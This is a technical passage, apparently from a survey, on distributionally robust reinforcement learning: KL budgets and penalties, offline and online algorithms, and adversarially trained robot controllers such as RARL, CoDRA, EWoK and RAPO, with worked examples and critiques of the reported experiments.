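The best earlier upper bound gives 10,000,000 for this example, so the new one is better at every budget in the table, by a factor of about 30 at δ = 0.1. The upper and lower bounds agree when the adversary is very weak or nearly strong enough to force the worst outcome. The gap between them is widest for modest budgets, which a designer is most likely to choose. The paper's introduction gives an overall limit on the gap that would be 100 here, but its comparison by regime implies the 316 in the table.

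The gap is much smaller when no transition is very rare. If x is at least 1 − γ, the gap is at most 1/√(1 − γ), or about 3 at γ = 0.9.

Once δ reaches the worst-path threshold of log(1/x) (6.9 in the example), the sample complexity drops to |S||A|/x, with no dependence on ε, because the learner only has to see each possible transition once. About 4,600 samples give a 99% chance of seeing the trap. Learning against an extreme adversary can therefore take less data than learning against a moderate one, although the resulting policy may be far too cautious to use.

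The dependence on x arises only for certain divergences. For a total variation budget, the best possible rate, which the paper quotes from earlier work, is |S||A|/((1 − γ)²ε²) times the smaller of 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). Rare transitions matter less there because the budget limits how much probability the adversary can move. The probability of a trap that starts at 0.001 can rise by at most δ, whether or not the learner knew about the trap.

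### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the learner works from a fixed dataset and can't collect more data. There may also be too many states to estimate a separate distribution for each, so the learner has to generalise across them.

Zhang and colleagues avoid taking the logarithm of a single sample by first learning the average Z(s,a) = E[exp(−V(s′)/λ)]. Because Z is an average, ordinary regression can estimate it, with a neural network if necessary. Their algorithm, robust fitted-Z iteration, repeatedly fits Z to the values of exp(−V(s′)/λ) in the data. It computes V from the previous fit as the maximum over actions of r − γλ·log Z.

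Their guarantee requires the data to cover every state and action that any policy might reach under a range of disturbed dynamics. The number of samples needed grows with the square of λ·exp(1/(λ(1 − γ))), the same factor as in the trap example. At γ = 0.9, with rewards of at most 1, the squared factor is about 740 at λ = 10 and nearly 500 million at λ = 1. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the exponential is unavoidable or a product of their proof, though they cite results in similar settings that suggest it is unavoidable.

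Tang, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*, assume that every transition distribution is a mixture of d underlying distributions, and that the learner knows the mixing weights for each state and action. The adversary distorts the underlying distributions rather than each transition separately, which rules out many unrealistic combinations of distortions. The penalty is λ times the weighted average of the d divergences.

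Their algorithm, R2PVI, works backwards from the last of H steps. For a KL penalty, each step goes as follows:

1. For every transition in the dataset, compute exp(−V(s′)/λ) from the value estimates for the following step.
2. Regress these numbers on the mixing weights, which gives one estimate of Z for each underlying distribution.
3. Raise any estimate below exp(−H/λ) to that level, since the true value can't be lower, and take −λ times the logarithm.
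4. Combine the results into Q-values, then subtract a margin that is larger where the dataset contains less relevant data.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest adjusted Q-value.

The margin in step 4 makes the learner avoid actions that look good only because there is little data about them. It accounts for errors in estimating p, whereas the adversary accounts for differences between p and the real environment.

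If the dataset of K trajectories has adequate coverage, the policy's robust value is below the best possible by at most about √λ·exp(H/λ)·d²·H^(3/2)/√K. For a task with H = 20 steps, exp(H/λ) is 2.7 at λ = 20 and about 22,000 at λ = 2. The corresponding bound for a total variation penalty has no exponential factor. Tang and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that the coverage term in their analysis is unavoidable, but it doesn't establish whether a better algorithm could avoid the exponential factor.

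Adequate coverage means that the data include the states and actions the best robust policy would encounter under any dynamics the adversary might use. A penalty limits these dynamics implicitly. The adversary can lower the next state's value by at most V_max, so it never chooses a divergence above V_max/λ, where the penalty would exceed any possible reduction. On the ramp at λ = 5, this limit is 2, and the adversary uses a divergence of 0.335.

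Earlier methods for KL budgets in the same linear setting assumed that the multiplier stays above some positive number. Tang and colleagues object that this assumption is hard to verify and that the number may be extremely small, which would make those methods' own exponential factors enormous. With a penalty, the designer knows λ in advance and can see how hard learning will be before collecting data, although this doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to learn against a strong adversary.

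Tang and colleagues tested R2PVI on a small artificial problem with five states, 16 actions and three steps. They used a dataset with a sample size of 100, collected by taking random actions in the nominal environment, and disturbed the first transition in the tests. A non-robust algorithm with the same kind of margin did better than R2PVI under small disturbances and worse under large ones. Lowering λ made R2PVI's policy more robust. They also compared R2PVI at different values of λ with a budget method at different values of δ. The two methods covered about the same range of average rewards, which supports the idea that λ and 1/δ play similar roles.

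The other test was an American put option, which gives its holder the right to sell at a price of 100 at any of 20 steps. The market price rises or falls by 2% at each step, with equal probability in the nominal environment. This problem doesn't satisfy the linear assumption, so the guarantee doesn't apply. R2PVI still matched the budget method's robustness for suitable settings. It took about as much computing time as the non-robust algorithm, and less time than two budget methods did, because it doesn't search for a multiplier for each of the d components at every step. The time saving is probably the most reliable finding, since it follows directly from the formula. The robustness tests are too small to show much about realistic problems.

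A learner can also combine stored data with fresh experience. For a total variation penalty, Panaganti and colleagues show that the stored data then need to cover only what the best robust policy encounters in the nominal environment.

### Learning by acting in the nominal environment

An online learner gathers all its data by acting in the training environment, so it has little data on states that are rare there. Ordinary reinforcement learning can safely ignore a state that is rare enough, but here the adversary may send the agent to that state often, so the agent needs to know how to act in it.

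He et al. measure this difficulty with the supremal visitation ratio, C. For each policy, state and step, they divide the probability of being in that state under the worst-case dynamics by the same probability under the nominal dynamics. C is the largest of these ratios, and it equals 1 when there is no adversary.

In one example from He and colleagues, the agent reaches a critical state with probability b in the nominal environment and b + 1/3 in the worst case. Here C equals 3 + 1/b. If b is 0.01, C is 103, and an agent that trains for 1,000 episodes reaches the critical state about ten times. It has ten actions to compare there, so it can try each about once. They ran this example with 1,000 episodes and found that the learned policy fell further behind the best one as C increased.

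Earlier online methods avoided the problem by using total variation and assuming that the environment contains failure states, which have zero reward and no exit. The worst-case dynamics then move probability only towards failure, where no decision matters. A KL adversary can also make poor but survivable states more likely, such as the stall on the ramp.

ORBIT, an algorithm by He and colleagues, handles both budgets and penalties. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from all the data collected so far and computes robust Q-values backwards from the last step. It adds to each Q-value a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that action more often, then chooses the actions with the highest totals and records what happens. The bonus has the opposite sign to R2PVI's margin because an online agent benefits from trying uncertain actions, while an offline learner cannot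 find out whether it was wrong.

The performance measure is regret, the total shortfall in robust value over all K training episodes. For large K and a KL penalty, ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most about:

(1 + λ·exp(H/λ)·√|S|) · H·√(C·|S||A|·K)

With a KL budget, the factor in front becomes 1 + H√|S|/(δx), which depends on the smallest probability instead of the exponential. In both cases the regret per episode shrinks towards zero as training continues. He and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(C·K) on some problem, so ORBIT's dependence on C and K is the best possible. They construct budget problems where C is 2^(2|A|), which makes the unavoidable regret grow exponentially with the number of actions.

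*Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) extends online learning to large or continuous action sets by keeping the policy random and close to a reference policy, but only for total variation.

He and colleagues tested ORBIT on a problem with five states and three steps. They moved a growing share of one good transition's probability to a state with no reward. The non-robust policy's reward dropped sharply as the disturbance grew, and beyond a disturbance of 0.6 every robust version did better. Budgets and penalties gave similar results.

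They also used Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. In training, the agent moved in its intended direction 90% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. In testing, the environment reversed the agent's chosen action up to 30% of the time. After 1,000 training episodes, the robust policies beat the non-robust one in most cases. Training took less time with a KL penalty than with a KL budget, as one would expect, since the penalty version doesn't search over λ.

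The theory explains less of the Frozen Lake result than it might seem to. In training, the agent never moves backwards across open ice, so no KL adversary can produce the reversed moves. The policy's success must come from a general caution around holes. He and colleagues also replaced the bonus with one that doesn't depend on how often the agent has tried each action, so the experiment didn't test the exploration method in the proof. They set λ to 0.1 for the KL penalty in a task of 25 steps, which makes exp(H/λ) about 10¹⁰⁸. The regret bound is too large to be useful at that setting, yet the algorithm learned a good policy in 1,000 episodes.

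## Adversaries trained alongside a robot controller

The state of a walking robot consists of a dozen or more joint angles and velocities. Exponential tilting describes the worst KL-limited distribution over next states, but its normalising constant is an integral over all of them, and an ordinary simulator produces only one at a time. The designer may also want a limit unrelated to KL divergence, such as a maximum force on the robot's foot. Researchers therefore often train a second neural network to search for the worst case by trial and error.

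A learned adversary weakens the guarantee because it may miss the worst dynamics. With a budget of 0.1 on the ramp, the robust value is 6.39, but a half-trained adversary that had only found the probabilities (0.62, 0.23, 0.15) would give an estimate of 7.35. The return against a learned adversary is therefore an upper bound on the robust value, and a policy can look robust just because the adversary is weak.

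### An actor and a disturber

An early version of the idea comes from Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which they presented at a conference in 2000 and published in a journal in 2005. They train three functions at once. The actor chooses a control torque u, the disturber chooses a disturbing torque w, and the critic estimates the value of each state. The reward at each moment is:

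r(x, u) + c·w²

The actor is trained to raise the total and the disturber to lower it. The term c·w² adds to the total, so a push w helps the disturber only if it reduces the rest of the total by more than c·w². For Gaussian noise with variance σ², the coefficient c corresponds to a fixed multiplier λ, with c = λ/(2σ²).

The actor and the disturber both move at every time step and learn from the same signal. Each adds a little random variation to its output. When the outcome is better than the critic's estimate, the actor shifts towards the variation it just tried, and the disturber shifts away from its own.

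Morimoto and Doya first tried the method on a pendulum near its upright position, where the dynamics are almost linear. They started training from a controller that already kept the pendulum stable. The learned value function converged to the exact solution from H-infinity control, and the learned actor and disturber came close to their exact solutions.

The harder task was to swing a 1 kg pendulum up from below and hold it upright. Standard reinforcement learning did this in fewer swings than the robust method. With the mass raised to 3 kg and the friction coefficient raised from 0.01 to 0.3, only the robust controller succeeded.

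The penalties on torque help explain this result. They were 0.04 per unit squared for control torque and 0.0484 for disturbing torque. The formulas for the two best responses imply that the disturber cancels about 83% of the actor's torque at every moment, so the actor learns to control the pendulum with about a sixth of the torque it commands. Tripling the mass cuts the effect of a given torque to a third, which is a smaller reduction. Morimoto and Doya also warn that no solution exists if c is too small, the same breakdown as with the cart. They show results for only one changed pendulum, so the experiment gives little evidence of how far the robustness extends.

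### Pushing a walking robot

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to simulated robots with legs. Their method, RARL, gives the adversary the negative of the controller's reward, with no penalty for larger disturbances. The adversary can push with any force up to a fixed limit.

Both networks act at every time step, but RARL trains only one at a time, keeping the other fixed. It trains the controller for a number of iterations, then the adversary, and repeats.

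Pinto and colleagues chose where the adversary could push in each task, aiming at the robot's weak points:

- On a pole balanced on a cart, it pushes the middle of the pole.
- On a two-legged "half-cheetah", it pushes the torso and both feet.
- On a three-link swimmer, it pushes the centre.
- On a one-legged hopper, it pushes the foot.
- On a two-legged walker, it pushes both feet.

The simulator computes the next state after each push, so the resulting transition distribution is always valid and needs no normalising constant. However, a KL adversary usually couldn't choose this distribution, because these simulators are deterministic and any push that changes the next state produces one with zero nominal probability.

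For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers from different random starting points and compared them with controllers from the same learning algorithm without an adversary. The pendulum was easy for both methods. On the other four tasks, RARL's controllers earned more reward on average and varied less, even when nothing pushed them. They also kept more of their reward when the robot's mass or the friction of the ground changed. (Pinto and colleagues left the swimmer out of this test because those changes hardly affect it.)

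The gain without any pushes is surprising, because a controller that is optimal for the nominal dynamics can't do worse under those dynamics than a robust one. Ordinary training must have stopped short of the optimum. Some of RARL's benefit may come from better exploration, since pushes take the robot to states it would otherwise rarely visit.

In another test, Pinto and colleagues trained a new adversary against each finished controller. RARL's controllers again did better, but they had already trained against adversaries of the same kind. The tests with changed mass and friction are stronger evidence of robustness, because the adversary in training could only apply forces.

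The learned pushes make physical sense. When the cart is still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the pole is upright and the cart is moving fast, it pushes in the direction of motion, so the cart has to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

### When the two learners do not settle

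*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that most methods of this kind use gradient descent-ascent, in which the controller takes small steps that lower the cost and the adversary takes small steps that raise it. This procedure can fail to converge even in very simple games.

Suppose the controller picks a number x, the adversary picks a number y, and the cost is x·y. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are x ← x − 0.1y and y ← y + 0.1x. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the pair spirals outwards, and after 100 updates it is 64% further from the solution than at the start. If the players take turns updating, the pair stops drifting outwards but keeps circling.

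Subtracting a penalty of ½y² from the adversary's objective changes its update to y ← y + 0.1(x − y). After 100 updates, the distance between (x, y) and the solution is less than 1% of its original value. A penalty on the adversary can therefore stabilise training as well as limit pessimism.

Training can also fail because the adversary is too strong. Pinto and colleagues found that very large forces make learning unstable, and in the extreme case the adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task. The controller then has nothing to learn from, because all its options look equally bad. For this reason, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) sets a separate force limit for each task, with smaller limits for sensitive systems such as the Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, where higher forces make the controller's policy collapse.

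Other remedies change how the adversary learns. In fictitious self-play, the adversary sometimes uses its current strategy and sometimes an average of its past ones, which keeps the controller from adapting only to the latest attack. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) cites an earlier comparison with RARL in which a partly cooperative form of fictitious self-play produced the most robust agents. The Stackelberg paper replaces simultaneous play with a game in which one player commits first and the other responds.

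*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) presents RACER, which combines a risk-sensitive objective with a term that keeps the critics' estimates consistent. On four simulated tasks, RACER's return rose steadily as the adversary improved, while the returns of other methods fluctuated or rose more slowly. These returns were measured during training, and a weaker adversary would also produce a smoother curve, so they are better evidence of stability than of robustness.

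### Choosing the worst of three simulators

Giving the adversary a short list of options can avoid two-player training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) uses three simulators per task, such as three carts with poles of different lengths. The controller acts only in the nominal simulator, but for each recorded state and action the algorithm computes the next state in all three. It then uses the lowest of the three estimated values in the Bellman target.

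Each simulator defines a valid transition distribution, so the adversary's choice is valid too. The adversary's strength depends entirely on which three simulators the designer supplies. The choice is rectangular, so the pole can be long at one step and short at the next.

Mankowitz and colleagues added this step to an existing algorithm called MPO and tested it on nine simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. The robust version did better than the ordinary one in all nine when they changed the robot or object in ways not included in training. It also did better at turning a cube to a target orientation with a simulated robotic hand, especially when the cube was small.

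Robust training uses more simulated outcomes than ordinary training, which could have explained the result. Mankowitz and colleagues tested this by training the ordinary controller for three times as many episodes, but its performance did not improve and sometimes got worse. They also tried domain randomisation, which trains a controller across varied simulators and averages the learning errors. With the same three variations, it did much worse than the robust method on the two tasks they tried. Even with 100 variations on one of these tasks, a pendulum swing-up, it did no better than the robust method did with three.

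The designer still has to guess well which conditions the controller will face. In the pendulum task, the test lengths were 1.5 to 1.7 metres, and performance improved as the longest pendulum in the training set approached that range. Mankowitz and colleagues also replaced the simulators with models learned from up to a million recorded transitions. Models learned from small datasets were too inaccurate to be useful. With more data, the learned models made controllers more robust to large changes than the true simulators did, perhaps because the models' small errors acted as extra disturbances. This advantage disappeared with still more data.

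### Reweighting the controller's own actions

The adversary in Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary (2019), *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, changes how often the controller takes each action. In state s, it can replace the policy π with any π̃ for which KL(π̃‖π) is at most δ(s). The worst choice is an exponential tilt over actions:

π̃(a|s) = π(a|s)·exp(−Q(s,a)/λ(s)) / Z(s)

Z(s) is a sum over actions, which is much easier to compute than an integral over next states. The resulting next-state distribution is an average of the nominal ones weighted by π̃, so it also sums to one.

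Many algorithms use a policy proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the actions are. The adversary's tilt changes this to exp((1/τ − 1/λ)·Q). With τ = 1 and λ = 2, this doubles the temperature. At λ = τ all actions are equally likely, and when λ < τ the policy favours the worst ones.

This adversary protects against poor value estimates early in training, so its budget shrinks with experience. In the experiments, the budget δ(s) is one over the square root of the number of visits to s, which gives 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 10,000. In the proof, the adversary has no budget in states visited less often than average. This helps the policy converge to the ordinary optimum, but it removes the protection in the states with the least data.

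With continuous actions, Smirnova and colleagues approximate the adversary's effect by the variance of the action values divided by 2λ, the same approximation that worked on the ramp for large λ. In their tests, the standard deviation of the return fell by 76% on a hopper and 78% on a two-legged walker, with almost no change in the average, and the robots moved more slowly and less abruptly. The tests used the same simulator dynamics as training, so they show that the policies were more consistent but don't show whether they could cope with a wrong model.

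### Learning a pessimistic model

In *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024) let the adversary choose the next-state distribution directly. They start from MBPO, which learns a model of the environment and trains the controller on trajectories that the model generates. Their version, RMBPO, adds a second network that shifts the model's predictions towards worse outcomes.

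Both networks output a mean and a variance for every state variable and for the reward. These numbers define a Gaussian, which integrates to one whatever the network's weights are. The KL divergence between the two Gaussians also has an exact formula, so the algorithm can penalise it directly. In the notation used above, the second network minimises:

KL(q‖p) + (1/λ)·E_q[ r + γ·V(s′) ]

This is the penalised objective divided by λ. The algorithm lowers the second term by sampling outcomes from q, then making the good ones less likely and the bad ones more likely. Herremans and colleagues first subtract the value of the current state from each outcome's value, which makes the updates less noisy. The subtraction doesn't change the average update, because q always integrates to one and so can't lower the probability of every outcome at once.

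Herremans and colleagues added a little random noise to the actions because a KL adversary can't change noiseless dynamics. Their method fixes λ and doesn't hold the divergence below a set limit, although they describe the adversary as staying within a KL budget. Their settings correspond to a λ of about 3.3 for a pendulum, 250 for a hopper and 1,000 for a walker.

RMBPO did better than MBPO in most tests with changes in mass, friction and action noise, using three training runs of each method. Its results often fell between those of non-robust methods and RARL, which the researchers expected because RARL can interfere with the simulator itself. In a separate study of the hopper, the adversary made the torso rotate faster and the leg joints rotate more slowly, which makes the robot harder to control. That study used values of λ from 5 to 100, so its adversaries were all stronger than the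 one in the main hopper test.

Herremans and colleagues set the adversary's learning rate to a tenth of the ordinary model's. They report that this significantly reduced the variance of the return, but give no figure.

### A fixed limit, a fixed price or a moving price

A fixed force limit is easy to set when the designer knows the physical disturbance, such as the strongest likely gust. But without a penalty for using force, the adversary pushes at the limit all the time if harm grows with force. A fixed penalty makes it push only when the robot is vulnerable, but the right penalty is hard to find. Herremans and colleagues needed values that differed by a factor of 300 across three tasks.

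The third option is to set a budget δ and let the algorithm find λ during training. After each batch of data, it applies the update:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + α·[ KL(q‖p) − δ ] }

Here α is a step size. If the adversary has exceeded its budget, λ rises and weakens it, and if the adversary has budget left, λ falls. The term in square brackets is the slope of the dual expression from the ramp example, so the rule performs gradient ascent on the same curve that bisection searched.

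On the ramp, suppose the budget is 0.1, the step size is 10 and λ starts at 5. The divergence is then 0.335, which exceeds the budget, so the first update raises λ to 7.35. The next two updates give 7.78 and 8.04, and λ converges to the correct value of 8.62. With a step size above about 77, updates near the solution would overshoot by more each time. In a real training run, the policy and the adversary change between updates, so the correct λ changes too and the step size matters more.

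A single λ for the whole task also controls only the average divergence, so enforcing a separate budget in each state would require a multiplier for each state, as in Smirnova and colleagues' method.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar change to methods that guard against false observations. It shows that the fixed weight these methods usually put on robustness is a Lagrange multiplier that is never updated. Its method instead raises the weight when the worst-case return is below a chosen limit and lowers it otherwise. This weight applies to the policy's robustness, so a larger value means more caution, whereas a larger λ means less.

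Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, use a moving price without a budget. Their adversary pushes a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) in three dimensions and pays ρ² per unit of squared force. Write J for the total discounted cost minus the adversary's payments. The update is:

ρ ← ρ + α·J

The rule raises ρ when the total cost exceeds the penalty, which is ρ² times the total squared disturbance, and lowers ρ otherwise. It settles where ρ² equals the ratio of total cost to total squared disturbance, so the rule searches for the lowest ρ at which the penalty is at least as large as the cost. Lee and Lee report that their controller tracked targets at lower cost than standard algorithms under severe disturbances.

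### Dividing the cost by the disturbance

The same two researchers later removed the explicit price. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, present CoDRA, short for cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training. The controller minimises, and the adversary maximises, the ratio:

C / D

C is the expected discounted cost of the task and D is the expected discounted sum of squared disturbances. The idea comes from H-infinity control, but the ratio gives no formal guarantee because it covers only the current adversary, not every possible disturbance.

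Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, log C − log D. For small changes in the adversary's policy, the gradient is:

∇C/C − ∇D/D

The adversary therefore gains from a larger push only if the cost grows by a greater percentage than the squared disturbance does. Multiplying the gradient by C gives ∇C − (C/D)·∇D, which is the gradient for an adversary penalized by C/D per unit of squared disturbance. CoDRA recalculates this penalty coefficient from the current data, so nobody has to tune it. The quadrotor rule settles at the same coefficient.

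The controller ignores D, so its updates have the same direction as in ordinary training and differ only in size. Any robustness comes from the disturbances it encounters.

In practice, CoDRA estimates C and D from batches of data with two critics, and treats the two denominators as constants at each update. It also adds 1 to each denominator to keep the updates from exploding. This offset may also affect whether the adversary keeps pushing. Suppose a task has a cost of 1 without any disturbance, and a push of size h adds 3h². Without the offset, the ratio is 4 at h = 1 but 103 at h = 0.1, so the adversary would shrink its pushes towards zero. With the offset, the ratio becomes (2 + 3h²)/(1 + h²), which rises with h, so the adversary keeps pushing. If a push added only 1.5h², the adversary would shrink its pushes towards zero even with the offset.

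### Two cart-pole experiments

Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on a cart that balances either a single pole or two poles joined end to end. They trained every method 20 times from different random starts. The adversary pushed a pole sideways with a force capped at 2.5 for the single pole and 5 for the double, so CoDRA still relies on a force limit. They then tested without the adversary, either applying a constant sideways force or changing the masses.

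The double pole is the harder task because an episode ends with a penalty of 10 if the tip falls too low. The table gives the mean cost and its standard deviation across the 20 runs. "Random force" is an ablation that replaces the learned adversary with a random push at every step.

| Test force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 ± 0.09 | 0.91 ± 0.90 (random force) |
| 2 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | 2.54 ± 1.45 (random force) |
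| 4 | 2.63 ± 0.74 | 5.13 ± 1.47 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 ± 1.20 | 8.01 ± 0.91 (RARL) |

CoDRA's advantage at forces up to 4 is much larger than chance would explain. At a force of 4, its controllers fell in 8% of episodes, while controllers trained with the other methods, excluding the random force, fell in 54% to 100%. At a force of 6, which is stronger than any used in training, CoDRA's lead over RARL is small and only marginally significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons.

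Training with a random force was the best alternative to CoDRA at low forces and in most of the mass tests, so an adversary isn't needed for much of the gain over ordinary training. CoDRA still had a clearly lower cost at every force, but its average cost over all the mass changes, 0.89, was not statistically distinguishable from the random force's 1.28. CoDRA did badly when the upper pole was twice as heavy and the lower one half as heavy, with a cost of 6.17 compared with 1.65 for the best method.

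As with RARL, the result without any force is suspicious. The ordinarily trained controller had about 30 times CoDRA's cost on the task it was trained for, so it had probably not finished learning. Longer training might narrow the gap.

The single-pole task is milder, and a fall doesn't end the episode. CoDRA was not the best method here on any of the three main measures.

| Training method | No force | Force of 6 | Worst change in mass |
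|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Randomised masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Adversary sometimes replaces the action | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Adversary blended into the action | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

The random force did worse than CoDRA under a strong push and had the highest cost of any method after a change in mass. This ablation is not an exact comparison, because the random force had a standard deviation of 3, so about 40% of its pushes exceeded the learned adversary's limit of 2.5. Costs also varied so much between runs that CoDRA's difference from the best method was not clearly significant on any measure.

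Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unrestrained adversary would do the most damage, and they leave a fuller explanation to future work. The offset is another possible reason. If pushes do only modest harm on the single pole, CoDRA's adversary may weaken during training, and the controller may learn little from it.

### Paying for caution

The single-pole results also show that training for robustness can worsen performance when nothing goes wrong. The two methods in which an adversary interferes with the action come from Tessler, Efroni and Mannor's work on action robustness. Although the adversary had only a 10% share of the control, the nominal cost was 7 to 13 times as high as with ordinary training, and neither method did better than ordinary training under the strongest force.

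Mankowitz and colleagues tried to reduce such caution by averaging the three simulators' values instead of taking the lowest. The resulting "soft-robust" controller did better than the worst-case one near the nominal dynamics, but fell behind as the dynamics changed more. In the main tests, which used larger changes, it beat ordinary training on eight of the nine tasks but never beat the worst-case controller. The worst-case controller was competitive with ordinary training even in the nominal simulator, so there was little excess caution to remove by averaging.

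A KL penalty would allow settings between the average and the worst case. Suppose the three simulators lead to next states worth 8, 6 and 1, so the average is 5 and the worst is 1. If the adversary starts from equal weights on the three and the penalty is λ = 5 per unit of divergence, the penalised value is 4.10.

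## Reweighting simulated outcomes: EWoK and RAPO

A program can't list every next state of a walking robot, but it can simulate a few and apply the tilting formula to them, using only the value V of each. Dividing each weight exp(−V/λ) by the sum of the weights gives a valid distribution over the simulated states, with no integral to compute.

### Resampling the next state

Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, introduced EWoK, which is short for "estimating the worst kernel" ("kernel" is another word for a transition distribution). Each training step goes as follows:

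1. The policy picks an action in the current state.
2. The nominal simulator runs that one step N times, which gives N possible next states.
3. The program picks one of them with probability proportional to exp(−V/λ), where V is the current value estimate.
4. The simulation continues from the chosen state, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains on the transition as if nothing had happened.

The learning algorithm needs no changes, because from its point of view the environment is just an unlucky one.

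In the theorem behind the method, the weights sum to one only when the constant subtracted from V is the penalised value, −λ·log Z. This value is hard to find exactly, so Wang and colleagues subtract the batch average instead. The substitution does not change the probability of picking each state, because the program picks states in proportion to their weights and any constant cancels.

EWoK makes a more important approximation by using one fixed λ everywhere. Wang and colleagues prove their results for a separate budget at each state and action, where λ would vary. With λ fixed, EWoK is in practice a penalty method. Wang and colleagues also prove convergence when the method alternates between finding the worst dynamics for the current values and computing the values under those dynamics, with the error shrinking by a factor of γ each round. The proof assumes exact calculations, not neural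 networks and small batches.

Small batches make the adversary weaker than the exact worst case. On the ramp at λ = 5, the exact adversary makes the robot fall 37% of the time, but resampling from ten draws gives about 31%, because some batches contain no fall. As λ approaches zero, the exact figure rises to 100%, but resampling can't exceed 65%, the chance that ten draws include at least one fall. The gap is larger for the trap with a nominal probability of 0.001. At λ = 1, the exact adversary raises that probability to 96%, but resampling from ten draws can't raise it above 1%.

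### What EWoK achieved

Many robot simulators are deterministic, so Wang and colleagues added noise during training to give the adversary different next states to resample. They added it to the cart's position in a cart-pole task, and to the actions in three tasks with a two-legged walker (standing, walking and running). At each step they drew 15 next states for the cart and 10 for the walker. They tried two standard learning algorithms on each robot.

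On the cart-pole task, EWoK's controllers lost less reward than ordinary ones when the researchers changed the noise, the masses, the pole's length or the strength of gravity. They also did better than controllers trained with domain randomisation, even though Wang and colleagues gave those an advantage by training a separate one for each parameter and varying that parameter during training. They trained EWoK only once, in the nominal simulator.

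On the walker, EWoK generally performed better than ordinary training when the noise pushed the actions in one direction or when joint damping changed. In the running task, its policies earned less reward under the nominal dynamics and more under disturbed ones. Lowering λ made the walker's policies more robust. Using very few draws limited the gain, but adding more didn't always help. EWoK added about an hour to the usual five or six hours of training on the walker.

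The theory doesn't explain all of this. The noise in the cart-pole task moves only the cart, whereas a longer pole changes how the pole swings. The longer pole's dynamics therefore have infinite KL divergence from the nominal ones, and resampling cannot produce them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic tests fall outside the KL assumption. As with RARL, the controllers seem to have learned generally cautious behavior that helps against disturbances absent from training.

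EWoK also needs to repeat the same step from the same state, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real robot. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) avoids this for a total variation budget. The worst case under that budget moves a limited amount of probability from the best outcomes to the worst state, so a single observed next state is enough. The learner replaces that next state with a fixed bad state if its value is above a threshold, and otherwise keeps it. On the ramp, a total variation budget of 0.1 amounts to recording one success in seven as a fall.

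Jiao and Li's method learns from one uninterrupted run, and its sample bound is no larger than that of ordinary Q-learning. But it stores a value for every state and action in a table, so it isn't ready to control a walking robot. The threshold trick also doesn't apply directly to KL divergence, because a KL adversary changes the probability of every outcome by a factor that depends on Z.

### RAPO: changing the targets

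Kim and Sreenath's RAPO (robust adversarial policy optimization) uses the same formula, but the robot's simulated experience stays nominal and the adversary appears only in the value targets. RAPO also has a budget δ at each state and action, so the program has to find λ each time.

RAPO needs an ensemble of K simulators with different physical parameters, such as mass. Each is deterministic, so next states vary only because the simulators do. One round of training has six steps:

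1. The program runs the current policy in the nominal simulator and records what happens.
2. For each recorded state and action, it draws m next states from the ensemble, and the critic estimates their values.
3. A network called AdvNet predicts 1/λ from the state and action. Bisection then corrects the prediction so that the tilted weights fit the budget.
4. The program computes a robust value from the m outcomes and puts it in the Bellman target.
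5. PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm) updates the policy and the critic.
6. The program shifts weight towards the simulators in which the policy does worst, ready for the next round.

In RAPO, the robot learns that bad outcomes would lower its return, but the algorithm never sends it to them, although Kim and Sreenath describe AdvNet as steering simulated runs towards them. If nominal training rarely reaches a state, the policy gets little practice there, even if the worst-case dynamics would often lead to it. EWoK sends the simulated robot to the bad state, so its policy can learn to recover.

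The network's role is also less clear than its name suggests. Kim and Sreenath introduce it because searching for λ at every step would be too slow, yet the algorithm still runs a bisection after each prediction. If the bisection always finds the λ that meets the budget exactly, the network supplies only a starting guess.

The target also differs between the main text, which uses the budget formula −λ·log Z − λδ, and the detailed pseudocode in the appendix, which omits the −λδ term. On the ramp with a budget of 0.1, the full formula gives the correct robust value of 6.39. Omitting the term gives 7.25, so the value falls from the nominal 8 by less than half as much as it should.

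Oddly, the second version, which omits the λδ term, suits AdvNet's training better. That training lowers the target and penalises any divergence above the budget. Without the λδ term, lowering the target means reducing λ, and the penalty stops λ from falling too far. With the term, the target is highest at the correct λ, so lowering it moves the predicted λ away from the correct value, and the bisection has to correct the error.

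### A batch of m samples allows a divergence of log m

Both methods divide each sample's weight by the total:

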